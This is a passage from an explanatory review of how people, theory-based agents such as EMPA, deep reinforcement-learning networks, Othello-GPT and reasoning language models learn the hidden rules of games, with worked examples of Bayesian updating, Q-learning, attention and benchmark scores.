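P(frames | θ, actions) ∝ ∏<sub>t</sub> P(movements<sub>t</sub> | θ<sub>S</sub>) × P(contacts<sub>t</sub> | θ<sub>I</sub>) × P(ending<sub>t</sub> | θ<sub>G</sub>)

Here θ is a complete description, θ<sub>S</sub> is its list of objects, θ<sub>I</sub> its contact rules and θ<sub>G</sub> its conditions for winning and losing. The product runs over every time step t, and each factor also depends on the current state of the game. This split lets EMPA learn each part largely separately. For example, a collision between a blue block and the avatar gives EMPA evidence about the rule for that pair but doesn't change its beliefs about how red blocks move.

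A level might contain a white avatar, a blue block, an orange block and a red block that moves. The red block starts in the same row as the avatar and comes one square closer on each of the first four steps. An object that moves at random either stays put or goes in one of four directions, with equal probability, so it would do this with probability (1/5)<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 625. A chaser would do it every time. So before anything has touched the red block, the evidence favours "chaser" over "random mover" by 625 to 1.

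EMPA next plans a route to the blue block, because contacts it hasn't seen yet are the most informative events. Suppose for simplicity that the block can have only four effects: it stops the avatar, moves when pushed, goes into the avatar's inventory or destroys the avatar. Each starts with a probability of 1/4. The avatar touches the block, which disappears, and the inventory now contains one blue item. The other three rules gave this outcome a probability of zero, so "the avatar picks up blue blocks" goes from 25% to 100% after one touch. EMPA assumes that objects of one kind all behave alike and that the same contact always has the same effect, so it has now learned the rule for every blue block in every later level. No blue blocks remain and the game is still going, so EMPA can also rule out clearing them away as the whole aim.

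The avatar then reaches the orange block, which vanishes, and the player wins. The player still doesn't know whether orange blocks vanish on any contact or only if the avatar is carrying a blue item, but could find out by going straight to the orange block on the next level.

EMPA plans by using its most probable description of the game to simulate sequences of actions, searching for one that leads to a win or to a contact between objects that it hasn't yet tested. It scores simulated states higher for completing a useful step, such as getting a key, and for moving closer to one, because a search that rewarded only wins would rarely find a long solution. It skips states that are too similar to ones it has already considered, and it looks further ahead when the game is predictable than when objects are moving fast.

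### People, EMPA and deep networks on 90 games

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Each person played six games, so 20 people played each one. Every object was a single-coloured block, and the colours differed from player to player, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its appearance. Each game had four to six levels with the same rules but different layouts. People typically learned a game in a few minutes, or several hundred actions.

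The measure of learning efficiency was

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who completed all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps would score 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. EMPA was more efficient than people on roughly two-thirds of the games and less efficient on roughly a third. On 79 of the 90 games, it was within a factor of ten of human performance. That is a loose standard, since a player who needed ten times as many steps as a person would still meet it. But the Double DQN, a neural network, was much further from human performance. It was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, a newer network that learns Atari games faster, did no better on average.

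In one game, Bait, the player has to push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. The Double DQN won the first level as fast as people did, but needed 250,000 steps to solve the first two and never solved the rest.

Like people, EMPA headed directly for objects it hadn't tried yet and touched deadly objects only a handful of times in total, whereas the network typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times. Unlike people, EMPA sometimes kept looking for new ways to win after finding one, because nobody had told it that most games have only one. It also had an advantage in fast games, which paused until it chose each move, while people had to play in real time.

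In Botos and colleagues' later comparison on 12 VGDL games, people solved 75% of the levels they attempted and EMPA solved 64%. Even this comparison is inexact, because people had only a minute per level. Overall, the results are good evidence that EMPA learns these games at roughly human speed, but weaker evidence that it learns them the way people do.

### The objection that EMPA started with the right concepts

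The obvious objection is that EMPA's designers gave it the language in which the games were written, so it never had to discover that a game can contain chasers, keys or things that vanish when touched. It also received a symbolic list of the objects, their positions and the effects of their contacts, so it didn't have to interpret a picture. Ahmed and colleagues argue more broadly that, in practice, researchers design the set of theories such an agent can consider by hand for each new set of games, while people can evidently form many other kinds of theory.

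Tsividis and colleagues reply that they wanted to model how people learn from the knowledge they already have, not to explain how intelligence could arise from nothing. People come to a new game with concepts of objects, agents and goals. Tsividis and colleagues included the deep networks only to show how much such knowledge might help, and they say explicitly that these networks aren't serious alternative accounts of human learning.

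Researchers also showed that the right concepts aren't enough by themselves, by testing versions of EMPA that had the same language of rules but a weaker way of exploring or planning. When they replaced its search for untested contacts between objects with mostly random exploration, it failed badly on many games because it almost never stumbled on a long sequence, such as pushing several boxes into holes and then fetching a key.

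The reply works as a defence of EMPA as a model of fast learning once a player has suitable concepts, but it doesn't show that people's concepts resemble VGDL or explain where people get them. EMPA allows objects to affect each other only by touching, so it couldn't represent a switch that opens a door on the other side of the room, which most people would understand after trying it once or twice. The Zendo agent with built-in knowledge had the same weakness. Tsividis and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach would work as well in worlds that fit the agent's hypothesis space less closely.

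### Evidence from brain recordings

If people do build theories of a game, their brain activity should show signs of it. In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) looked for these signs with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. In the scanner, 32 people each learned six VGDL games, again with plain coloured shapes. They played nine levels of each game for a minute at a time, and later levels introduced new things to discover.

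The researchers used EMPA to estimate what a player's theory would be at each moment and when it would change, then looked for brain activity that matched these estimates. They found signs of the current theory in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. These signs briefly grew stronger when the theory changed. Activity linked to changes in the theory appeared there and in the occipital cortex and the fusiform gyrus, which are involved in vision. Tomov and colleagues suggest that prefrontal areas use the theory to predict what the player will see, and that visual areas compute the errors in these predictions, which trigger revisions to the theory.

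This fits theory-based learning, but another account of rule learning might also predict that brain activity changes when a player discovers a rule. EMPA's theories also explain only a small part of the recorded brain activity. Botos and colleagues found that the internal states of reasoning models predicted the same kind of recordings about ten times better than a numerical version of EMPA's theories, although that version left out EMPA's exploration and planning.

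### Writing the rules as a program

Ahmed and colleagues tried to make this approach work without VGDL. Their agent, TheoryCoder, uses a large language model to write its theory as a Python program that predicts what each action will do. The program might include the rule that pressing "up" moves the avatar up one square unless something immovable is in the way. Python can express almost any rule, including rules for the kind of remote-controlled door that EMPA couldn't represent. There are far too many possible programs to check one by one, so TheoryCoder relies on the language model to propose plausible ones.

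TheoryCoder plans at two levels. It first sketches a plan using general concepts such as "move to", then searches for individual moves that its program predicts will carry out each step. If a plan fails, the program must contain a mistake, so TheoryCoder carries out an exploratory plan, gives the language model the results and prompts it to correct the code.

One of the test games was *Baba Is You*, in which the rules are words on the board. The player can push the words to form a new rule, such as "rock is flag", which turns rocks into flags. TheoryCoder succeeded more often than agents that used a language model to plan the moves directly, and it needed less experience and generalised better.

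This only partly answers the objection to EMPA. The researchers wrote TheoryCoder's general concepts themselves, assuming that an agent would have learned them earlier, and they acknowledge that people still need to design a hypothesis space by hand. The language model also has vast knowledge from pretraining, which can include knowledge of particular games. That is part of the reason TheoryCoder's designers had to build in less knowledge than EMPA's did.

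## Why networks trained on a single game need so much experience

EMPA starts with a language for describing games, and TheoryCoder draws on what a language model has learned from text. A deep Q-network has neither and must learn everything from the screen and the score. DeepMind published the best-known version in 2015, after training it separately on each of 49 Atari games. It needed weeks of play per game, mostly because it learned little from each move.

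### One step of learning

The network takes in the last four frames of the screen and produces one number for each possible action. Each number, Q(s, a), predicts the total future reward if the player takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. The program usually picks the action with the highest number, but sometimes picks one at random to try something new.

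The action brings a reward r, which is zero if the score doesn't change, and leads to a new situation s′. The program can now make a better-informed prediction, called the target, and subtract the old prediction from it to get the error δ:

δ = r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and Q⁻ is a slightly outdated copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting at every step. The program then adjusts the weights θ:

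θ ← θ + α δ ∇<sub>θ</sub>Q(s, a)

The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub>Q(s, a) gives which way to change each weight to raise the prediction and how strongly each weight affects it. The learning rate α scales the change.

Suppose a network has only two weights, 0.4 and 0.8, and two numbers, 1 and 2, describe the screen. The network multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, so its prediction is 2. The player then earns one point, and the best prediction for the next screen is 3. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, so the error is 1.97. The gradient of a weighted sum is its inputs, so with α at 0.01 the weights rise by 0.0197 and 0.0394. The new prediction is 2.0985, which closes 5% of the gap to the target.

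The real network has over a million weights. The program stores its moves in a memory and, after every four new moves, trains the network on a random batch of stored ones. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the developers switched this memory off.

### Why each move teaches so little

In the two-weight example, a learning rate of 0.2 would have closed the whole gap in one step. But the same weights produce the predictions for every other screen, so a step that large could ruin many of those predictions. The target of 3.97 is also unreliable, because only one point of it is a reward the player received and the other 2.97 is the network's own estimate. Small steps average out these errors, but the network then needs many steps to learn.

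Rare rewards make this worse. In a game that gives one point after ten correct moves in a row, a network whose predictions all start at zero learns at first only from the tenth move, because the first nine produce no error. Once the prediction for the tenth move has risen, the prediction for the ninth can start to rise, followed by the eighth, and so on back to the first. If each update closes 10% of the gap, the prediction for the last move alone needs 22 updates to get within 10% of its correct value.

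Before any of this can start, the player has to stumble on the reward. If there are four possible actions at each step and only one sequence of ten earns the reward, a player that moves at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Most games are easier, because many different sequences earn some points. EMPA avoids the problem almost entirely by planning a route to each object it hasn't yet touched. An untrained Q-network can't do this because it has no representation of objects. Its input is a grid of brightness values, and it has to learn which patches of the screen belong together and which ones matter.

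### From 926 hours of play to two

The 2015 network's standard training run was 200 million frames per game. Atari games show 60 frames per second, so this is about 926 hours, or more than 38 days of continuous play. In 2019, Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed a test called Atari 100k to encourage faster learning. It allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or about 111 minutes, per game.

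Researchers report results on a scale where 0% is the score of random play and 100% is that of a human reference player:

human-normalised score = (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Kaiser and colleagues' program had a median score of 14% across the games. Two years later, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported a median of 109% and a mean of 194% for a program called EfficientZero. The 2015 network had a median of 96% and a mean of 220%, but it had played 500 times as much.

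EfficientZero learns a model of the game and tries out sequences of actions in it before choosing a move. Earlier programs of this kind trained their models on little more than rewards and predicted values, which are only a few numbers per move. EfficientZero also trains its model to predict its own internal description of the next screen, which is at least a few hundred numbers, so it can learn a lot even from moves that earn no points. It also predicts the total reward over several moves instead of the exact moment of each reward. In Pong, for instance, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost.

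Looking ahead isn't essential. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, got above 100% with BBF, a descendant of the deep Q-network that doesn't look ahead. (The figure is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all results.) BBF has a much larger network and makes eight updates per action, compared with one every four actions for the 2015 network. Training this often on so little experience would normally make a network fit its early moves too closely, so BBF periodically resets some of its weights and partly randomizes others.

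Progress on the test since then seems to have been slower. In November 2026, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks side by side and set the targets from the average of their predictions to make the targets less noisy. The five networks together scored 96%, against 84% for a single BBF network. One network about as big as all five combined scored only 72%, so the gain didn't come from size. All three runs used two updates per action to save computing time. BBF had already passed 100% with eight, so 96% is not a record. As of July 2025, EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor to EfficientZero, held the record, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025).

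### What a human-normalised score hides

A score of 100% after two hours sounds like human learning speed, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

Average scores hide large differences between games. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists scores for DreamerV3, another program that learns a model of the game. Normalised scores set random play at 0% and the human reference at 100%. In Boxing, DreamerV3 scored 82 points, against 12.1 for the human and 0.1 for random play, which is 683%. In Alien it scored 1,118, against 7,128 for the human and 228 for random play, which is 13%. The average of these two games is 348%, although the program is far below human level at one of them. Over all 26 games, DreamerV3 had a mean of 125% and a median of 49%. The interquartile mean prevents a few easy games from dominating, but it also ignores the worst quarter of results. When BBF came out, no program had reached human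 level on all 26 games.

The human reference is also modest. The scores come from the same DeepMind tester as in the 2017 Atari study, who had only two hours' practice per game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses these fixed scores. Expert players score far higher. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes programs that average more than 10,000% of the human reference but still fall well short of human world records.

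A more important limitation for measuring learning speed is that the score reflects only a player's final performance. A program that matches the tester after two hours may have been far behind for most of that time. Beginners in the 2017 study mostly caught up with the tester within 15 minutes.

Atari 100k also helps the programs by leaving out games that need advanced exploration or memory. For a set of harder Atari games, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still used 200 million training frames per game, the same number DeepMind used in 2015. The two hours also don't include what the designers learned. Schwarzer and colleagues tested which components BBF needed by running many versions of it on the same 26 games, so its settings reflect some experience of those games beyond the two hours.

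Better algorithms get much more out of the same amount of play. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports a median score of 12% for the original deep Q-network and 125% for DreamerV3, both after 10 million frames per game, or about 46 hours. But an Atari score combines seeing, exploring, learning the rules and reacting quickly, so it can't show which of these improved.

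### Different rules are hard for people and for networks

The Game of Hidden Rules, with its board of coloured shapes and four buckets, removes most of these complications. The network receives a symbolic description of the board instead of a picture, and it gets feedback after every move on whether the move was allowed, so rewards are neither rare nor delayed. Networks trained from scratch still needed hundreds or thousands of moves, so the remaining causes must be enough to make learning slow on their own.

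In their 2023 experiments, Pulick and colleagues compared people with two learning algorithms. One was a deep Q-network. The other, REINFORCE, adjusts the probability of each move directly instead of predicting its value. Each algorithm learned each rule 50 times from new random weights. There were four basic rules, all equally easy to satisfy by luck:

- each shape has its own bucket;
- each piece goes into the bucket nearest its quarter of the board;
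- pieces go alternately into the bottom-left and top-right buckets;
- pieces go into the buckets in clockwise order, starting at the top left.

People found the four rules about equally hard. Only one of the six pairs differed significantly in difficulty, and only just (p = 0.049), though with so few people per rule, the study could have missed moderate differences. For both algorithms, every pair differed significantly. The nearest-bucket rule was easiest for both, followed by the alternating rule, the clockwise rule and then the shape rule, which was by far the hardest.

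Surprisingly, "stars go top left" is harder for the network to learn than a rule about quarters of the board, probably because of how the input represents the pieces. For each shape, the network receives 36 numbers, one for each square, which are 1 where there is a piece of that shape and 0 elsewhere. A star in one corner and a star in the next square therefore have nothing in common as inputs. A person has to learn four facts, one per shape, but the network at first has to learn something closer to 144, one for each shape in each square, with nothing in its input to show that the 36 facts about each shape are the same.

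Mathew and colleagues found support for this in August 2026, when they compared grids like these with lists of pieces. With grids, their newer kind of network needed a median of 9,413 moves to learn a shape rule and 32,638 to learn a clockwise one. With lists, it needed 683 and 738, so the large difference in difficulty between the two rules almost disappeared. In the 2023 experiments, the shape rule had instead been the harder one, so there is no fixed set of rules that networks find hard.

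Another of their experiments shows how little a network may understand of a rule it has partly learned. They trained grid-format networks with pieces on only half of the squares, arranged like the white squares of a chessboard. When they placed pieces on the other squares too, error rates typically rose from 25–35% to 55–75%. On the nearest-bucket rule, the error rate exceeded 80%, worse than guessing. The change would hardly affect a person who had learned this rule.

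### Why permissive rules help networks but not people

Pulick and colleagues also made more permissive versions of their rules. These should be easier, because more ways of playing count as correct.

| Basic rule | More permissive version | Effect on people | Effect on both algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shape has its own bucket | One shape may go anywhere | No clear difference | Easier |
| Each shape has its own bucket | Each shape has two buckets | No clear difference | Easier |
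| Nearest bucket | Pieces in two of the quarters may go anywhere | No clear difference | Easier |
| Bottom left, then top right | Either bottom bucket, then either top bucket | Harder | Easier |
| Clockwise | Every second move is free | Harder | Easier |
| Clockwise | The last two of every four moves are free | Harder | Easier |

The algorithms' results partly reflect how the study measured difficulty. It counted the errors an algorithm made before mastering a rule, and an algorithm makes fewer errors under a permissive rule, even if it learns no faster, because fewer moves are wrong. The results for people are more surprising. They had to make ten correct moves in a row, which is also easier to do by luck under a permissive rule, yet they took longer under such rules.

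Pulick and colleagues suggest that people partly work by eliminating possible rules, and a refused move eliminates more of them than an accepted one. Suppose a player suspects that stars belong in the bottom-left bucket, when the real rule is that pieces go into the buckets in clockwise order, except that every second move can go anywhere. A star accepted on a free move seems to confirm the player's idea, although any other piece would have been accepted too. The player can keep getting such false confirmations for a long time. A Q-network only needs to find moves that are accepted, not a rule that explains the results, and a permissive rule accepts more moves.

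This explanation fits the results well, but the experiment didn't test it directly. It also doesn't explain why people had no trouble with the permissive shape and position rules. In those versions, whether a piece may go into a bucket never changes during play, so people may more easily catch a false confirmation by trying the same kind of piece again.

### Learning one rule before another

Mathew and colleagues also tested whether experience with one rule helps a network learn another. They trained a network on the first rule and used its weights as the starting point for learning the second. They then divided the number of moves this network needed to learn the second rule by the number needed when training from scratch. A ratio below 1 means the first rule helped.

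With the list format, a network that had learned one rule generally learned related rules faster. This was true of different bucket orders and of rules that assign shapes or colours to buckets. Learning an unrelated rule first tended to slow the network down. With the grid format, the results were erratic. In several cases, a network that had already learned the clockwise rule took longer to relearn it than a network with random weights took to learn it for the first time.

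Learning simpler rules first helped most clearly with a rule that combined two of them: remove the pieces in reading order, and put each into the nearest bucket. After learning the two parts separately, a network using the list format needed only about a fifth as many moves to learn the combined rule as it did from scratch. A network using the grid format needed about as many moves either way.

A second combined rule gave each colour its own bucket and required the buckets to be filled in clockwise order. Learning both parts first cut the list network's moves by about half. Learning only the clockwise part first slowed it down, so that it needed more than 1.7 times as many moves as when it started from scratch. For some pairs of unrelated rules, learning one first more than tripled the moves needed to learn the other.

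Mathew and colleagues conclude that the list format leads networks to form more reusable concepts. The evidence is mixed, because on the second combined rule the grid network gained even more from learning the colour part first, with a ratio of about 0.13. They describe all this work as exploratory, since they made hundreds of comparisons from small numbers of runs. Even so, the results suggest that a network can reuse part of what it has learned if its input represents each piece as a single object, although people had to supply that representation in these experiments.

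### Learning the rules from records of games

A network can also learn a game without playing it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of the board game Othello. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network received only lists of moves, each named by its square, and learned to predict the next one. It was not given the board or the rules.

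Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games in which both players chose legal moves at random. At up to 60 moves per game, that is over a billion moves. After this training, the network's top prediction was legal 99.99% of the time. Another version, trained on about 140,000 games from human tournaments, made illegal predictions about 5% of the time. The first network can't simply have memorised its games. The researchers removed every game that began with one of the four opening moves and trained a new network on the rest. In games that began with the missing move, the new network's predictions were still legal 99.98% of the time.

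The researchers tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes, small separate networks used to extract a fact from another network's internal activity. Their best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time about whether a square was black, white or empty. A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the internal activity until the probe's output matched a different board. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which is strong evidence that it uses something like a board to choose its moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the board is easier to read as "my discs" and "your discs" than as black and white, which makes sense for a network that has to predict both sides' moves in turn.

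A network can track the board well without having one general rule for how it changes. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, found many neurons that respond to local patterns, such as a move on a particular square with certain discs beside it. Together, these local responses usually give the correct state of the board. This would help explain why the network needed so many games. A person learns once that trapped discs change colour and applies the rule everywhere, whereas a network that relies on local patterns has to learn much the same thing again for different squares and directions.

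Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested the coherence of such networks in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move, and a network that understands the game should allow the same continuations after both. The network trained on random games passed this kind of test almost perfectly, but the one trained on tournament games did badly, even though their ordinary accuracy was much closer. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games give much less evidence about what the rules allow.

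Even the random-game result leaves open what a network would carry over to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues trained Othello networks further on small amounts of data from new tasks that depended on the board. The networks tended to treat different boards as the same when those boards allowed the same next moves. They had learned the distinctions needed to predict legal moves but often missed the others.

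## How pretrained models learn new rules from context

Othello-GPT learned its game by adjusting its weights over millions of recorded games. A large pretrained model can instead learn a new game in context, without changing its weights. After each move, the software running the model adds the move and its result to the model's input. The model processes the whole record again before choosing its next move, so it can play differently as the record grows.

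### How attention uses the record

Nearly all these models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, which lets each part of the input draw on the others. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) gives the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK<sup>T</sup>/√d) V

The network turns each piece of the input into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query (a row of Q) represents what information would be relevant to that piece, the key (a row of K) represents what kind of information the piece contains, and the value (a row of V) contains the information itself. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how well they match. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the lists, keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax function then turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100, and the network averages the values using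 those percentages as weights.

Suppose the record has three entries: touching red killed the player, touching blue put an item in the inventory, and touching green did nothing. The player is now next to a red block. If the entries' scores are 3, 0 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, so the information passed on comes mostly from the entry in which red killed the player.

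This retrieves only one fact, but a transformer has many layers of attention, and later layers can compare and combine what earlier ones retrieved. The queries and keys depend on weights learned in training, so no programmer decides what to retrieve. When the training texts are varied, inferring the kind of text from the earlier words helps the network predict the next word. Training can therefore produce fixed weights that carry out a learning procedure.

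### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that this procedure amounts to Bayes' rule. In one example, the language model GPT-3 was given a prompt that described Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ended with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". It could have continued with her profession, but the examples made nationality the more likely topic.

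In their account, a hidden "concept" determines how each training document runs. A short biography, for instance, usually goes from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it can do the same with a prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ<sub>concept</sub> p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt)

Tenenbaum's model makes the same calculation in the number game, but with rules instead of concepts. Each example in the prompt shifts probability towards the concepts that fit it.

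Prompts don't look much like training documents, however. Few biographies go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples are misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still settles on the right concept, given enough examples, if every rival concept θ satisfies

Σ<sub>j=1…k</sub> KL<sub>j</sub> > ε<sub>start</sub> + ε<sub>delim</sub>

Here k is the number of words in an example, and KL<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly the j-th word counts against θ on average. The two ε terms limit how much the start of each example and the join before it can distort the evidence. If each example favours the right concept by 5 to 1 and its join can weaken this by at most a factor of 2, the example still favours it by at least 2.5 to 1. After five examples, the odds are nearly 100 to 1.

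They also trained small networks on artificial documents generated in this way. The networks learned in context, and the hidden concepts were crucial for this. Even LSTMs did, although these older networks have no attention and instead carry forward a running summary of what they have processed.

The proof assumes that the model predicts its training documents perfectly and that the concept behind the prompt was among those in training. The second assumption is a problem for newly invented games, because no training document followed their rules. The account can explain how a model recognises a familiar task, but a new game requires the model to combine familiar elements in a new way.

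### Objections to the Bayesian account

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) tested whether a transformer could solve tasks it hadn't been trained on. In each task, the transformer had to infer a hidden numerical relationship from pairs of inputs and outputs. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like a Bayesian learner that considered only those tasks, and it couldn't solve new ones. When trained on more than roughly 2,900 tasks, it learned much like a transformer trained on an unlimited variety, and it could solve new tasks that a Bayesian learner limited to the training tasks couldn't.

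That rules out only one version of the Bayesian account. The transformer may still have approximated a Bayesian whose prior covered all relationships of that general kind. If so, varied training can give a model a much wider hypothesis space than the list of tasks it trained on, which could help it learn new games.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, raised a more general objection. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian's predictions must satisfy what mathematicians call the martingale property:

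p(Z<sub>n+1</sub> = z | Z<sub>1</sub>, …, Z<sub>n</sub>) = p(Z<sub>n+k</sub> = z | Z<sub>1</sub>, …, Z<sub>n</sub>)

After n examples, a model's prediction for the next example must be the same as its prediction for one much further ahead. Suppose a model has seen ten flips of a bent coin and gives heads a 60% chance. It then makes up 50 more flips and predicts again. Its prediction may rise in one run and fall in another, but the average over many runs must stay at 60%, because the invented flips contain no information about the coin.

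Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three simple artificial settings. The property held when the models generated only a few examples, but their predictions drifted over longer runs. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as it should have. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. Their results show that these models weren't exact Bayesians, but people aren't either, and Bayesian models still predict many human judgments. The property also doesn't apply to a whole game record, where the order of the moves matters.

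*The Bayesian Reflex* describes a rival account in which transformers learn in context by running something like gradient descent, the method of small corrections used to train networks, while their weights stay fixed. Researchers have shown that suitable transformers can do this. Both accounts can be true, because this one describes how a model computes its conclusions, while the Bayesian account seems most useful as a rough description of the conclusions themselves. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the Bayesian account to large language models in this way.

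### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

A model can also learn how to pick up new rules by training on games instead of text. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes an agent called AdA that plays in a simulated 3D world. Hidden rules determine what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. In one task, AdA has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. AdA can create one by bringing the right pair of objects together, but bringing the wrong pair together destroys an object it needs.

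In training, AdA got up to six tries at each task. The world was reset after every try but AdA's memory wasn't, so using the early tries to find out the rules helped it do better on later ones. Deep reinforcement learning adjusted the weights over 100 billion steps, which is more than 400 years of play at the game's 7.5 steps per second. The tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, and the software chose ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA at that point. Training took about five weeks on 64 chips.

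The team then froze the weights and tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks. It did better with more tries on more than 80% of them. In the black-cube task, it experimented with different pairs in its first tries, then chose the right one immediately.

The team also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks, after the people had practised on 23 others. On most tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply over repeated tries as people's did. The rates of improvement are better evidence than the scores, because some people reported lag that may have lowered their scores. AdA also had less to discover than somebody starting an unfamiliar video game, because both it and the people were given the goal.

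AdA's training seems to have limited what it could learn. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't, and such situations were extremely rare in its training. It also stopped improving after about 13 tries, but a version trained with up to 24 tries per task kept improving for longer. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than training on a pool of 200 million. A network without attention failed to adapt, but adding attention brought its performance close to the transformer's.

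### A discovery in a reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes out its intermediate reasoning, unlike AdA, whose memory is a mass of numbers. Botos and colleagues published traces from their experiments with VGDL games, including one in which DeepSeek-V3.2 learns Zelda. The prompt described only the possible actions and the answer format, with no hints about the game.

The model received a list of coloured objects and their positions: dark blue at (6, 9), green at (8, 2) and orange at (17, 4). It first wrote more than 12,000 characters of reasoning, mostly about which object it controlled. It then tried moving up, and dark blue went from (6, 9) to (6, 8), which showed that it controlled the dark blue object.

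The model next worked out that green was 8 squares away and orange 15, so it planned to visit green first. By move 17 it was on its way to orange, and its reasoning had shrunk to a few lines per move. On move 33 it stepped onto green while carrying orange, and won. It concluded that the goal was probably to take orange to green, which is correct, because orange is the key and green is the door. For its second attempt, it planned to go straight to orange and then to green, which takes 27 moves if nothing is in the way.

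On move 71, the model touched a gold object and died. One of its hypotheses had been that gold was treasure, but it now inferred that gold was dangerous and might be an enemy. The researchers had used colour names to hide what the objects were, but even a colour name can mislead a language model.

Written reasoning clearly helped DeepSeek-V3.2, even though such reasoning isn't always an accurate account of how a model reached its answer. When Botos and colleagues turned reasoning off and left only observations and actions in the record, the share of levels the model solved fell from 65% to 18%. This removed both the model's thinking and its notes for later moves, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

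### How closely the models matched people

The full experiment, published in May 2026, compared eight open-weight reasoning models (five from the Qwen3.5 family and three from DeepSeek) with the 32 people from Tomov and colleagues' brain-scanning study. Two groups of people each played six games. Both groups played five of the same games, so the study's "12 games" include only seven different ones.

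To compare learning speeds, the researchers counted the moves each player needed for its first win on a level, then measured how far the models' distribution was from people's. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the average amount by which one distribution has to shift to turn into the other. They applied it to the logarithms of the move counts, so the difference between 20 and 40 moves is treated as equal to the difference between 200 and 400.

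Suppose people need 25, 50 and 100 moves on three occasions and a model needs 50, 50 and 200. Pairing these counts from smallest to largest gives ratios of 2, 1 and 2. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.69, 0 and 0.69, and the distance is their average, 0.46.

| Learner | Distance from people | Typical ratio of moves |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the closest model | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 1.6 |
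| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the furthest model | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 22 |
| EfficientZero V2, including its warm-up levels | 3.22 | 25 |

The ratios assume natural logarithms, which fit the medians the study reports for each game. Seven of the eight reasoning models came closer to people than EMPA did, even though EMPA's designers had given it the language the games were written in. But the models' prompt included the general hints about grid games.

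A model with a small distance isn't necessarily as good as people. The measure treats faster and slower learning alike and includes only the levels a player won. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the most human-like distribution but wasn't among the three models that solved the most levels.

The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 65% of the levels and the weakest solved 11%, compared with 75% for people. These figures probably understate the models' ability. A model had to win a level twice in a row to advance, while people moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, and the levels a model never reached seem to count as failures. On average across games, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 87% of the levels it reached, compared with 76% for people. But this comparison unfairly favors the model, because it had no time limit and the levels it didn't reach were the later ones, which are usually harder.

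The models were clearly worse at using what they had learned. EMPA and EfficientZero V2 needed medians of 34 and 40 moves for each later win on a level, not far from people's 32, but all the reasoning models needed more. Botos and colleagues attributed this mainly to models replaying their first winning route. But they found almost no such replaying in the DeepSeek models, which still needed more moves than people, so there must be another cause.

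### Writing a game's code from a record of play

A player can win a level without knowing all the rules. In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026) asked two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, to write a game's full VGDL description from a record of at most ten frames of play. They used nine games.

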